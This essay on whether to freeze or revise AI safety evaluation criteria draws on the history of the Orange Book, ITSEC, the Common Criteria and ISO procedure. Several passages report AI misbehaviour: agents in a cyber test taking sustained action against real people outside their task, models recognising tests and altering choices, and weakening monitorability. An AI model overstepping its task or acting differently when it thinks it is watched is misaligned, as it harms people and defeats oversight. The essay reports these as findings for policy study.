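# When to Freeze AI Safety Criteria and When to Keep Revising Them: Lessons from Information Security Standards

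## What it means to freeze or revise criteria, and who decides

Evaluation criteria are the written requirements, tests and thresholds used to judge a product. For a safe, they might set the number of minutes the door must resist a drill. For an AI model, they might consist of several hundred questions about making dangerous pathogens, plus a score above which the developer must add safeguards before release. Governments have written computer security criteria since the 1970s, and since 2023 several have started writing criteria for AI.

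Much of the AI work happens in AI safety institutes. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the earliest ones, in Britain, the United States and Japan, as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They test models, do research, help develop standards and work with their counterparts abroad. The British institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), has studied more than 30 of the most capable systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A developer can ignore an institute's criteria unless a law or contract makes them binding.

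Whoever writes criteria has to decide when to stop changing them and whether to write them alone or with other countries. The two decisions are easy to mistake for one.

### When to fix a version, and whose version

Freezing criteria means fixing a version, for a stated or open-ended period, so that people can build, test, buy or legislate against it. Revising them means replacing that version as knowledge, attacks or products change. Halfway measures include official interpretations, which settle what a criterion means in a particular case without changing its wording, and sunset dates, which are expiry dates set in advance for a criterion or certificate. Freezing risks lock-in, where people keep using a criterion they know is inferior because changing it has become too hard. If criteria change constantly, firms have no stable target to build to, and results can't be compared from year to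 year.

A country can run a national scheme, with criteria from its own authority and its own arrangements for testing and approval. Or it can adopt an international standard, a document that a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) approves by consensus. A middle course is a mutual recognition agreement, under which one country accepts another's certificates or test results. Certification is a formal statement that a named version of a product met the criteria. The American standard for encryption modules, FIPS 140, uses the word validation instead.

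AISI tests whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, can break into computer networks. In August 2026 it reported that, during one of these tests, agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed the design of the tests, and could resume most of the work by 1 October. AISI did not need any other country's agreement to pause, change or resume its tests.

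AISI could just as well have fixed its test for five years if a ministry had wanted a stable measure. Thirty countries could adopt the same test and leave it unchanged for a decade, or they could agree on a procedure for a joint laboratory to supply new tasks every month. National criteria tend to change faster than international ones because of how committees vote, but committees can change their voting rules.

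### Four things one can freeze

Safety criteria have parts that become outdated at different speeds, so "freeze the criteria" is too coarse an instruction. In the hacking test, the vocabulary defines what counts as an agent or a successful intrusion. The testing method sets how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use, and who grades the result. The test items are the particular networks to attack, and the pass threshold is the number of successful attacks at which the model counts as dangerous. A government can fix any one of these parts and leave the others open to revision.

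Terminal-Bench shows how a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, can be revised by changing only its tasks. This public benchmark tests AI agents on work done through a computer's command line. According to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, version 3.0 came out in July 2026 and version 4.0 in August. Version 4.0 dropped eight of the 74 tasks. Two had become too easy, since every model of the latest generation solved them five times out of five, and two more had solutions circulating publicly. The team dropped the other four because models refused them or because they had quality or compatibility problems. It also repaired 19 of the remaining tasks and added none. Version numbers keep these changes manageable because each score is tied to a specific version, so scores from 3.0 and 4.0 aren't treated as results on the same test.

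Countries also agree more easily on some parts of a standard than on others. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that standards bodies had so far concentrated on terminology, had begun work on risk management, and had done much less on measurement and product testing. It suggests leaving safety thresholds to a group of like-minded countries, because a threshold reflects how much risk a society will accept. That seems right, since even with better science on how often a model succeeds at an attack, people would still have to decide what rate is acceptable.

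The Common Criteria, the main international criteria for evaluating computer security, provide a common language for writing security requirements. A protection profile is a set of requirements, written in that language, for one type of product, such as a firewall. This separation lets the requirements for firewalls change while the language stays fixed.

### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO and IEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies and committees, each with one vote. They share a sub-committee for AI. ISO divides the making of a standard into six stages:

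1. **Proposal.** The countries that take part in the relevant committee vote for three months on whether to start. A simple majority must approve, and at least five countries must actively support the project and nominate experts.
2. **Preparation.** A working group writes successive drafts. Its experts sit as individuals and do not represent their countries.
3. **Committee.** The participating countries comment and vote on the draft, for as many rounds as consensus takes.
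4. **Enquiry.** All ISO members have three months to vote and comment. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.
5. **Approval.** Members hold a final two-month yes-or-no vote under the same thresholds.
6. **Publication.**

Under the quarter rule, a minority can send a draft back to the committee. If 40 countries vote, eleven votes against are enough, even if the other 29 strongly support the draft.

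According to *Opplæringstrinn II*, a Norwegian training course in standards work, this process takes up to 36 months by default, or as little as nine if it goes straight from the proposal to the enquiry draft. On the default timetable, a standard proposed in November 2023, when Britain announced its AI safety institute, could have taken until November 2026 to come out. After publication, a standard typically comes up for revision every five years, though the committee may reopen it sooner.

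Existing standards can also take a fast track. A member body can submit its national standard directly to the enquiry vote, skipping the working group and committee drafts. Other countries can still ask for changes, but they start from a finished text that somebody else wrote. This matters a good deal for the choice between acting and waiting, because a country that writes its criteria first has something to submit.

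### The pull of trade law

ISO and IEC standards are voluntary until a law refers to them. In the European Union, firms that follow a type of European standard called a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply with an EU law. Governments have a separate duty under the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under Article 2.4, a member that needs a "technical regulation", meaning a mandatory rule for products, must use the relevant international standard as a basis for it if that standard exists or its "completion is imminent", so the duty can begin before the committee finishes its work.

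The same article lets a member depart from the international standard where it would be an "ineffective or inappropriate" means of reaching a legitimate objective. The barriers agreement, an annex to the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, lists national security and the protection of human health or safety among those objectives. A government that thought an international AI test was outdated could therefore make a decent case that the test was ineffective. Article 2.3 also limits the freezing of domestic rules, since a member may not keep a regulation once the circumstances that led to it no longer exist.

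The rule has gaps. According to Du's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, voluntary standards fall under a separate Code of Good Practice, which governments must ensure their central standards bodies follow. The agreement excludes specifications that a government writes for its own purchases. It covers goods, so it is unclear how far it applies to an AI model that customers use as an online service.

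### Why AI tests go out of date

A test of a safe's door stays useful as long as drills stay much the same. AI tests stop being useful sooner, for at least three reasons.

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it can no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and found 29 of them highly saturated. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. A benchmark counts as highly saturated at 0.7 or above, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors.

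The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues counted questions. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 10,000 items is weighted as if it had 100. That choice increases the uncertainty and raises the index. When they used the full number instead, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same band of saturation. They also found that hidden test questions gave no protection, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks had them.

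Saturation also means something different for a safety test than for a benchmark that ranks models. A test with a threshold has to show which models exceed it, but doesn't have to rank them. If every leading model gets full marks on a test of dangerous knowledge, the regulator knows that they all exceed the threshold, but not by how much.

A cruder problem is leakage, in which test items end up in the text developers use to train their models, and the models then recall answers they should have had to work out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) by giving them a test question and letting them keep writing past the end of their answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a well-known programming test, along with the reference solutions and, in one case, the original typing error.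 DeepSeek's comparable model reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every leaked item across 20 benchmarks as wrong, the Baidu model fell from first to last among the four. This recount may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those problems unaided, but the copying is hard to explain without leakage. HumanEval has been public for years. A safety institute can keep its test items secret, but then outsiders cannot check them.

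The third reason is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, cites this figure from the company's documentation and criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating in which direction the model's behaviour shifts.

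Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied at OpenAI did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. This is the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they thought they were being watched. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. If that holds more widely, a frozen and published test has a weakness even if its questions never leak, because a model can still pick up the test's purpose. Such effects may also become harder to detect. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report from AISI's testing that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI agents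 are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

All three processes mainly damage the test items and have little effect on the vocabulary. Test recognition also affects the method, because testers may have to change how realistic a test looks and how much they disclose about it.

### Acting first or waiting

The best case for national bodies acting first is that they are quick and learn from applying their own criteria. A single institute can withdraw a bad test within weeks, and some faults appear only when real products are tested. If this argument is right, early national criteria should have exposed problems that no committee foresaw, and later international standards should have borrowed from those criteria.

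The case for waiting for an international standard starts with cost. A firm that sells in ten countries may have to pass ten versions of much the same test, or may face rules that no single product can satisfy. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) say that one of the main advantages of consensus standards over government regulation is that they cross borders easily, though they grant that accountability often slows the process. If the advocates of waiting are right, countries that moved early should have made firms pay for the same test several times, and should have struggled to give up their own rules once an international version arrived.

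## The Orange Book: the first national criteria for computer security

The United States published its first national criteria for computer security in August 1983, when there was no international standard to wait for. The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover, set out seven classes for rating operating systems, the programs that run a computer and share it among its users. Government evaluators used it for about fifteen years, until the Common Criteria replaced it.

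Two of the fullest accounts of the Orange Book come from insiders. Lipner, who wrote *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), reviewed the drafts and later cancelled a product designed for the highest class. He thinks the criteria did more harm than good. Schaefer, who wrote *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, helped write the criteria and thinks the ones that followed were worse.

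### A military problem

In the 1960s computers began to serve many people at once, through terminals in different rooms. The American armed forces wanted to keep secret files on machines that people without a security clearance also used. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command, for instance, ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally had to classify a mission. A Defense Department panel reported in 1970 that existing technology could not safely keep such users apart. Teams hired to break into existing systems nearly always succeeded, and when a manufacturer repaired the faults, a new team usually found others. In 1972 a second panel estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it had no computer that users with and without clearances could safely share.

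The military at first paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s Steve Walker, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, led a change in strategy. The government would write criteria, and manufacturers would build their ordinary commercial products to meet them. Walker proposed basing the work at the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) recounts how the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American government communications, told Walker in August 1980 that he would go to the President to stop the plan. The director then offered to support a centre inside the NSA. It opened in 1981 and later became the National Computer Security Center.

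By then MITRE, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, had produced a first set of criteria. Nibaldi (1979), in *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems*, described seven levels of protection, numbered 0 to 6, and expected the criteria to "grow and mature" as people understood the subject better. From level 2 upwards, a system had to enforce the military's rules for classified documents. Nibaldi's reason for using those rules was that the military had a settled policy that researchers had already written out in mathematical form, whereas civilian agencies and businesses were still debating their policies on protecting data. That made it easier to test a product against the military policy, but it didn't show that anyone outside the military wanted that policy.

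### The bet on mandatory access control

On most computers, the owner of a file decides who may read it, which is called discretionary access control. Under mandatory access control, the owner cannot override the system's rules. Each file has a label and each user has a clearance. Both consist of a rank, such as secret or top secret, and a set of categories, such as nuclear weapons. A clearance covers a label if its rank is at least as high as the label's and its categories include all of the label's categories.

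Users may read only the files that their clearance covers, and a program working with secret data may not write to a file with a lower label. The second rule guards against programs with hidden instructions. Suppose an analyst with a secret clearance runs a text editor that has been secretly altered to copy files. Under discretionary control, the editor acts with the analyst's permissions, so it can copy a secret document into a file that an uncleared colleague can open. The second rule blocks the copy however the editor has been altered. Bell and LaPadula, two researchers at MITRE, published the best-known mathematical model of these rules in 1973.

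The Orange Book added the rules halfway up its scale. A product also had to meet the requirements of every class below its own.

| Class | Main addition | Example in the first draft, May 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None: for products that failed the other classes | None |
| C1 | Users log in and can restrict access to their files | Unix |
| C2 | The system records what each individual does | RACF and ACF2, security add-ons for IBM mainframes |
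| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control for a defined set of users and files | An existing system with labels added |
| B2 | Mandatory control extends to everything; manufacturers must look for leaks through side effects, such as a disk filling up | Multics, a shared system sold by Honeywell |
| B3 | The security core is simple enough to analyse and test thoroughly | A planned redesign of Multics |
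| A1 | Same features as B3, plus mathematical proof that the design follows the security model | SCOMP, a secure Honeywell minicomputer, and KVM/370, among others |

The proof for A1 covered the design but not the program code. Early drafts had a further class, A2, for systems with verified code, but the drafters removed it in 1983 because they would have had to redefine it if the techniques ever became practical. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite a rate of two to six verified lines a day for trained specialists in one of the few completed projects. At that rate, one specialist would have needed between roughly 1,700 and 5,000 working days to verify SCOMP's security core of about 10,000 lines. It made sense to leave A2 out rather than freeze criteria for something that nobody yet knew how to do.

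The authors thought less carefully about demand. They expected manufacturers to start at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then move to the higher classes as the market grew. Staff at the Center called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". The authors also expected ordinary businesses to want labels. In 1981, RAND, a research institute, published a study for Walker's programme that looked at the need for trusted systems outside the military and proposed a rationale for marketing them.

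Schaefer had already seen how users reacted to labels. He had written the mathematical rules for ADEPT-50, a system the Pentagon used during the Vietnam War. It gave each new file the highest classification of any file opened in the session, and only people with access to all of those files could open the new one. Users kept creating files that nobody else could open. ADEPT-50 applied a different version of the rules than the Orange Book did, but this experience should have been a warning that people who had to work with automatic labels might dislike them.

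### Fifteen months of drafts

The Center presented a 43-page first draft on 24 May 1982 and planned to publish the final text that October. Industry and government sent enough comments to fill whole file drawers. Three more drafts followed, the last on 27 January 1983, and the 117-page Orange Book came out on 15 August. According to Schaefer, manufacturers lobbied for wording that would earn their own products the best rating, but they also helped remove impossible or ambiguous requirements. Nobody thought to ask experienced procurement officers, who would have to put the wording into contracts, to check it.

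The biggest argument was over how to structure the criteria. Anne-Marie Claybrook of MITRE proposed letting manufacturers choose from separate lists of security features and of assurance requirements, where assurance means the grounds for believing that the features work. Many people agreed with her, because a machine that only processes fixed transactions doesn't need every protection that a programmable one does. Roger Schell, the Center's deputy director, wanted a small number of ranked classes. He argued that procurement officers knew how to specify a purchase but could not judge which of several technical designs suited an application. With ranked classes, they could ask for "B2 or better" and consult a list of approved products.

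After Schell won, the Orange Book took its labels from bond ratings, partly to stop anyone from weakening the criteria later. C1 and B1 already had the lowest numbers in their divisions, so no one could add a weaker class beneath them.

### How requirements changed while the text stood still

After the Orange Book was published, the Center's managers refused to revise it. They wanted the Defense Department to adopt it as an official standard, which required the agreement of the armed services and many agencies, and they feared that any change would restart the argument. The department did not adopt it until 26 December 1985. Schaefer recalls that it was hard to accept having to defend "criteria we knew to be flawed" in the meantime.

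The 1985 edition changed little. *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a comparison of the two texts, lists new wording for a number of requirements, including a change from "tamperproof" to "tamper resistant" in one of them, but the classes stayed the same. The Department of Defense (1985) standard was mandatory for the department's organisations. Its foreword committed the Center to reviewing proposed revisions "biannually", but no third edition followed. Some products in the queue were still evaluated against the old wording. The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report Honeywell Multics MR11.0* (1986), published just over five months after the new edition, evaluated Multics against the 1983 text.

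The requirements changed through interpretation instead. IBM was the first manufacturer to be surprised. The May 1982 draft had named its product RACF as an example of C2, but in 1984 the evaluators gave it a C1. Lipner remembers that people at the time blamed object reuse, the rule that a new file must not contain remnants of a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought that enforcing it would slow the machine too much. Schaefer, who handed IBM the certificate, says the problem was that customers could switch off RACF's log of user activity to gain speed. Whichever account is right, the rating was not obviously unfair, since the rival product ACF2 got its C2 at about the same time and Lipner concedes that IBM should have seen the object-reuse problem by reading the text.

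Later drafts left out the examples, such as RACF, and apparently nobody checked them against the final wording. KVM/370, one of the examples for A1, could not tell which human user was active inside its virtual machines, so Schaefer thinks it would have received a D despite its strong design. Multics and SCOMP did reach the classes the draft had assigned them. A systematic check of all the examples would have exposed some of the conflicts before publication. Without examples, manufacturers and evaluators had to argue from the wording alone.

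Some of the Orange Book's terms were vague. A C2 system had to control access to "named objects", and the text listed files and programs as examples. Manufacturers asked whether a channel carrying messages between two running programs was also a named object. They also asked how far logging applied to the operators, who worked next to the machine and could pick up the printouts. The book's writers had worked in the same small field for years and thought the terms were clear, but they often disagreed with each other when asked such questions. Many of the evaluators were recent graduates without that shared experience.

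In 1985 the Center opened an online forum where evaluators and manufacturers could discuss the criteria. By 2000 it had more than 2,500 entries. One from March 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security", a definition that a manufacturer couldn't design a product to meet.

Demands for documentation grew in the same way. For C2 and B1, the Orange Book required a user's guide, an administrator's manual, test records and a short account of the design. By the mid-1980s evaluators insisted on extensive design documents, saying they could not understand the systems without them. This was reasonable, but manufacturers hired people to write documents that their own developers never used.

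The Center treated interpretations as a court treats precedents. Each went through rounds of proposal, comment and revision that took weeks to years, and evaluators could not give reliable advice until it was settled. Schaefer says interpretations always seemed to add requirements, which then applied to products already under evaluation. People at the Center called this "criteria creep". Some manufacturers gave up because their hardware had become obsolete while they waited.

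The Center also published the Rainbow Series, a set of guides with differently coloured covers. The catalogue entry for the 1985 standard at NIST, formerly the National Bureau of Standards, lists guides on configuration management and trusted distribution from 1988, and on formal verification and facility management from 1989. The National Computer Security Center eventually wrote another guide to consolidate nine documents on the kind of protection that C2 required. The guides were useful, and Schaefer still rates many of them highly. But a manufacturer who wanted to know what C2 meant in 1990 had to read the standard, the guides and the interpretations, and the evaluators might still disagree with the manufacturer's conclusions. A new edition would have put most of this material in one place.

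### Seventy-six evaluations

Lipner counts 76 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998. One was at C1, 32 at C2, 28 at B1, six at B2, five at B3 and four at A1. They covered fewer than 76 products, because manufacturers had successive versions of the same product evaluated. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had reached B2 or above.

Products built for the higher classes failed commercially. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP machines and never broke even. IBM developed a B2 operating system for personal computers, then gave it to a security company that Walker had founded. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) began planning an A1 system in 1981, had a prototype running by 1984 and started full field tests in late 1989. By then its customers were moving from large shared computers to individual workstations, and the product did not support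 Ethernet, the common way of connecting machines in an office. American export controls would also have hindered sales, even to NATO allies. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the project in 1990 because he expected it to lose money.

Government buyers did little to help. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote a developer who saw agencies ask for strong security in their requests for bids and then waive or weaken the requirement. Schaefer describes a case in which the Air Force specified a B2 system and a procurement officer struck out the requirement as anticompetitive because only Multics could meet it. The Air Force therefore could not order a B2 system until several manufacturers had built them, and manufacturers would not build them without orders. Other agencies demanded A1 for jobs where B1 would have done. Schaefer could not persuade the Center's own director, or most of its office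 chiefs, to use any commercial product on the approved list.

The Center lowered its target to C2. A 1987 policy required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, and the Center promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner thinks the policy worked because the number of evaluations rose and agencies soon found it hard to buy a commercial operating system that had not gone through a C2 evaluation. But manufacturers had completed only 30 evaluations by the end of 1992. The big increase came later, with 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995, before the annual figure fell back to between three and six. Long evaluations could explain the delay, but we can't tell from yearly totals alone how much of the rise was due to the policy.

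A C2 rating could also mean less than buyers supposed, because it could apply only to a setup that would have been of little use to most offices. As of summer 1996, for example, Microsoft's Windows NT held its rating only for a stand-alone computer with its floppy drive disabled, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger.

### Was it worth it?

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book's negatives appear to outweigh its positives. He credits it with establishing that governments could evaluate commercial products, making manufacturers more aware of security, and starting a process that led to international cooperation some twenty years later. Access controls and the other features of C2 are now common, although he leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway. The negatives he lists are the years of research and commercial effort spent on mandatory controls, formal models, excessive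 documents and features that customers never used.

Others who took part give more weight to the benefits. Faigin (2013), in *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a blog post for the thirtieth anniversary, credits "C2 by '92" with some of the security in Windows NT, on which later versions of Windows are based. An anonymous participant who replied agreed that the evaluations were "essentially a failure", as they yielded few products, most of them years behind the market, but called the Orange Book a "tremendous success" because it spread knowledge from a small government-funded community to the companies that made most computer products. Evaluation teams brought the knowledge to these companies, and engineers took it with them when they changed jobs. Another respondent pointed out how unusual it was for the NSA to discuss security openly at all.

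These are the memories of people who were proud of their work, and nobody has measured how far the ideas spread or what difference they made. The same is true of Lipner's claim about misdirected research. The agreement on the evaluations seems solid, since even the Orange Book's admirers don't argue that the evaluations produced the supply of highly secure systems the Center wanted. The best-supported benefits are a shared vocabulary, open discussion and the basic features of C2, and a much shorter document might have delivered most of them.

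### Bad timing, the wrong model or too few buyers

Schaefer maintains that the criteria had to come out by the 1980s, since manufacturers would not invest without a published, established standard. He also says that longer drafting would not have revealed many of the flaws, which the authors learned of only when evaluators tried to apply the text. If so, it made sense to publish in 1983. The mistake was to close the text that August, just before the first evaluations revealed its flaws, and to leave it largely unchanged after the Defense Department adopted it. An edition in 1987 could have settled what a named object was and specified which documents manufacturers should write.

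That would have saved a lot of money and frustration, but it probably would not have led to many more evaluations in the higher classes. The disputes over wording were especially common at C2 and B1, which account for 60 of the 76 evaluations.

Ambiguity made evaluations at the lower levels slow and expensive but didn't stop them, so it can't be the main reason so few systems earned the highest ratings. Delay also did some damage at the higher levels. Blacker, a system for securing a military data network, spent five years in evaluation before it received its A1 rating in 1991.

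The Orange Book's choice of security model did more harm, and clearer wording could not have fixed it. The Orange Book focused on preventing disclosure, while banks worried mainly about people altering data without permission. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) made the same complaint on behalf of commercial users, and added that the criteria contained little about networks and gave no credit for security beyond their specific requirements.

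Bell and LaPadula's model fitted even military work badly. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried it on a system for military messages, the result was almost unusable. Designers could make such systems practical by exempting trusted programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened the mathematical guarantee. John McLean, a researcher at the laboratory, described a hypothetical "System Z" that responds to any request by lowering every security label to the lowest level. He argued that it satisfied the model's central theorem while protecting nothing, though specialists dispute whether this refutes the model.

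Schell's ladder made the problem worse. Every class above C2 required labels, so a bank that wanted a rigorously checked system without them had no suitable class. Claybrook's separate lists would have allowed that combination, and European governments later separated features from assurance in their own criteria. Schaefer still defends the ladder because he thinks buyers cannot compare hundreds of slightly different combinations. He has a point about buyers, but a ladder helps them only if one of its classes meets their needs.

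Unwanted features explain part of the weak demand, but an estimate from Honeywell suggests that they don't explain all of it. When the company was planning a successor to SCOMP, its marketing staff estimated that the market for an A1 system would be at most 5% larger than for a B3 one. The two classes have the same features, so the difference reflects demand for mathematical proof alone. Honeywell dropped the proof. This is one company's guess about a product line that had sold badly, but it fits the behaviour of the agencies that asked for strong security and then bought something cheaper and more up to date.

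## How rival national criteria became the Common Criteria

Other governments liked the idea of the Orange Book but wanted their own criteria. In January 1989 Germany's information security agency published a set, and Britain's Communications-Electronics Security Group issued a memorandum for government systems. Britain's Department of Trade and Industry published manuals for commercial products, nicknamed the Green Book, in February. A French agency published the "Blue-White-Red Book" in July.

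The National Research Council thought the United States was partly responsible for Europe's separate criteria. Its 1991 report noted that the National Computer Security Center, which ran the Orange Book evaluations, did not consider evaluating foreign manufacturers' products part of its job. European companies therefore could not get Orange Book ratings, which gave their governments a reason to set up their own schemes. The Orange Book's narrow focus on military secrets was another reason.

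### ITSEC separates features from assurance

France, Germany and Britain, joined by the Netherlands, soon merged their work into the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). The Department of Trade and Industry's *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991), the British printing of the text, gives their reasons: they could pool their experience, manufacturers did not want different criteria in each country, and the basic concepts were already the same. A first draft came out in 1990 and drew hundreds of comments. Version 1.2, the one evaluators used, followed in June 1991.

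The National Research Council called this merger "remarkably easily attained". The drafters took their example sets of security features almost unchanged from the German criteria, and a language for stating claims about a product from the British ones. They had expected only to align existing texts but had to add to them in places. They approved the result provisionally for two years and intended to review it after that.

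Under ITSEC, a manufacturer first writes a security target, which lists the threats the product should counter, the features that counter them, and the level of assurance the manufacturer wants. The manufacturer can describe the features freely or choose one of ten example classes. Five of these, F-C1 to F-B3, reproduce the features of the Orange Book. The other five cover needs the Orange Book neglected, such as protecting data from alteration and keeping a system available. Evaluators then judge whether the features suit the threats, and rate how thoroughly the manufacturer has shown that they work, from E1 to E6. A product that fails gets E0.

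The drafters published a conversion table in which an Orange Book C2 corresponds to F-C2 with E2, and a B1 to F-B1 with E3. But a manufacturer could also combine F-C2 with E3, so that its product received roughly the scrutiny of a B1 product without needing B1's labels.

The National Research Council acknowledged that separating the two scales had drawbacks. Evaluators get faster when they judge the same few classes repeatedly. A short list of ratings also concentrates demand, so manufacturers can spread their costs over more customers. And, as Schell had argued, buyers who combine features themselves may choose badly, for instance by asking for elaborate access controls but no record of who used them. The Council still preferred looser criteria, because a fixed series of ratings is hard to extend when technology changes. At the time, every computer with an Orange Book rating had been evaluated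 without network software, although many customers would connect theirs to networks.

### An American draft that lasted five months

Canada and the United States each tried to combine the American and European approaches. Canada published version 3.0 of its *Canadian Trusted Computer Product Evaluation Criteria* in January 1993. In the United States, NIST and NSA drafted the *Federal Criteria for Information Technology Security* (1992). Its title page is dated December 1992, but the agencies later recorded that they made it public in January 1993. They meant it to become a federal standard and replace the Orange Book.

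The draft's most important idea was the protection profile. In ITSEC, the manufacturer decides what to claim. With a protection profile, a group of buyers, such as banks, sets the requirements first. A manufacturer then writes a security target explaining how its product meets them.

About 120 organisations sent more than 20,000 comments on the draft. NIST and NSA's *Federal Criteria for Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings* (1993) summarises the complaints. The draft had no requirements for networks, encryption or personal computers. Reviewers thought the profiles meant to reproduce the Orange Book's classes misrepresented them. Two-thirds of the building blocks for writing profiles did not appear in any of the draft's own profiles. One supplier feared that buyers would write too many profiles and split an already weak market into weaker ones. Others replied that writing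 profiles would be too expensive for that to happen.

Reviewers did want to keep the protection profile itself and a requirement on flaw remediation, meaning how a manufacturer handles faults found after sale.

At a workshop in Brussels on 4 February 1993, European specialists said that Europe and North America could now align their criteria, and a committee of senior European officials endorsed the idea a week later. On 2 June NIST and the NSA told their reviewers that they would leave the draft Federal Criteria unfinished and work instead on a joint project with Canada and the Europeans. They would give that project the useful parts of the draft and the reviewers' comments.

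### Six months of work that took years

The partners appointed an editorial board of six, with two Americans and one member each from Canada, Britain, France and Germany. The board was to start in the autumn of 1993 and finish in the spring of 1994. The partners instructed it to combine the best parts of the existing texts and to avoid inventing anything new.

ISO had been working on an international standard for the same purpose since 1990. According to the official history printed in Common Criteria (1999), progress was slow at first because of the amount of work and the "intensive multilateral negotiations" required. The partners nevertheless worried that ISO might finish before North America and Europe had agreed on a text. From 1994, ISO's working group adopted the board's drafts as its own. According to the same history, seven government organisations did nearly all the work.

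The work took far longer than the board had planned. Overbeek (1995), in *Common Criteria for IT Security Evaluation*, describes the draft of autumn 1994 as version 0.9, with gaps still marked for later definition. Version 1.0 followed in January 1996. The partners then tried it out on real products, held a public review and rewrote much of the text. They completed version 2.0 in April 1998 and published it in May. The sponsors issued version 2.1 in August 1999. It matches the text of international standard 15408, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Evaluation criteria for IT security* (1999), which is dated 1 December 1999.

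The Common Criteria website dates version 1.0 to 1994. That date almost certainly belongs to version 0.9, because Overbeek was still expecting version 1.0 when he wrote his report.

### A language in which every country could restate its own criteria

The Common Criteria have three parts: an explanation of the method, a catalogue of security features, and a catalogue of assurance requirements grouped into seven evaluation assurance levels (EAL1 to EAL7). Buyers pick items from both catalogues to write a protection profile, and manufacturers do the same to write a security target. If no profile suits a product, its manufacturer can have it evaluated against a security target alone.

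This design made the merger possible because each country could restate its old classes in the new criteria's terms. The 1994 draft included a sample profile called CS1, for ordinary multi-user operating systems. Overbeek matched it to C2 in the Orange Book, to F-C2 with E2 in ITSEC, and to equivalents in the Canadian and draft American criteria. The partners didn't have to decide whose criteria had been right. A single scale would have required them to agree on which features belonged at each level, and they disagreed about that.

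The Common Criteria project still had to settle how much freedom to allow in choosing assurance requirements. ITSEC had fixed levels of assurance, while the Federal Criteria offered 28 assurance components and no compulsory levels. Julian Straw, a senior evaluator at a British laboratory, told the 1993 workshop that he was not looking forward to explaining all of these components to customers. The Common Criteria ended up closer to ITSEC, with fixed levels to which a manufacturer may add individual requirements. NIST's November 1998 bulletin, *Common Criteria*, warned that unusual combinations could endanger acceptance abroad.

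### Windows under three schemes

Microsoft took successive versions of Windows through all three schemes.

| Scheme | Version and year | Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | Windows NT 3.5, 1995 | C2 | A single class sets both features and assurance |
| ITSEC | Windows NT 3.51, 1996 | F-C2, E3 | Features similar to C2; assurance one level above the C2 equivalent |
| Common Criteria | Windows 2000, 2002 | Controlled Access Protection Profile, EAL4 with flaw remediation | A profile that replaced C2; assurance roughly equal to E3, plus a procedure for fixing faults |

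Microsoft's *Windows NT E3/F-C2 Evaluations* explains that ITSEC's F-C2 required much the same features as the Orange Book's C2. But Microsoft could get more credit for additional assurance under the newer criteria. Under the Orange Book, it would have had to add labels to Windows to get anything better than C2. ITSEC gave it a higher assurance rating for the features Windows already had. Under the Common Criteria, it could also add flaw remediation, the requirement that reviewers of the Federal Criteria had been keen to keep.

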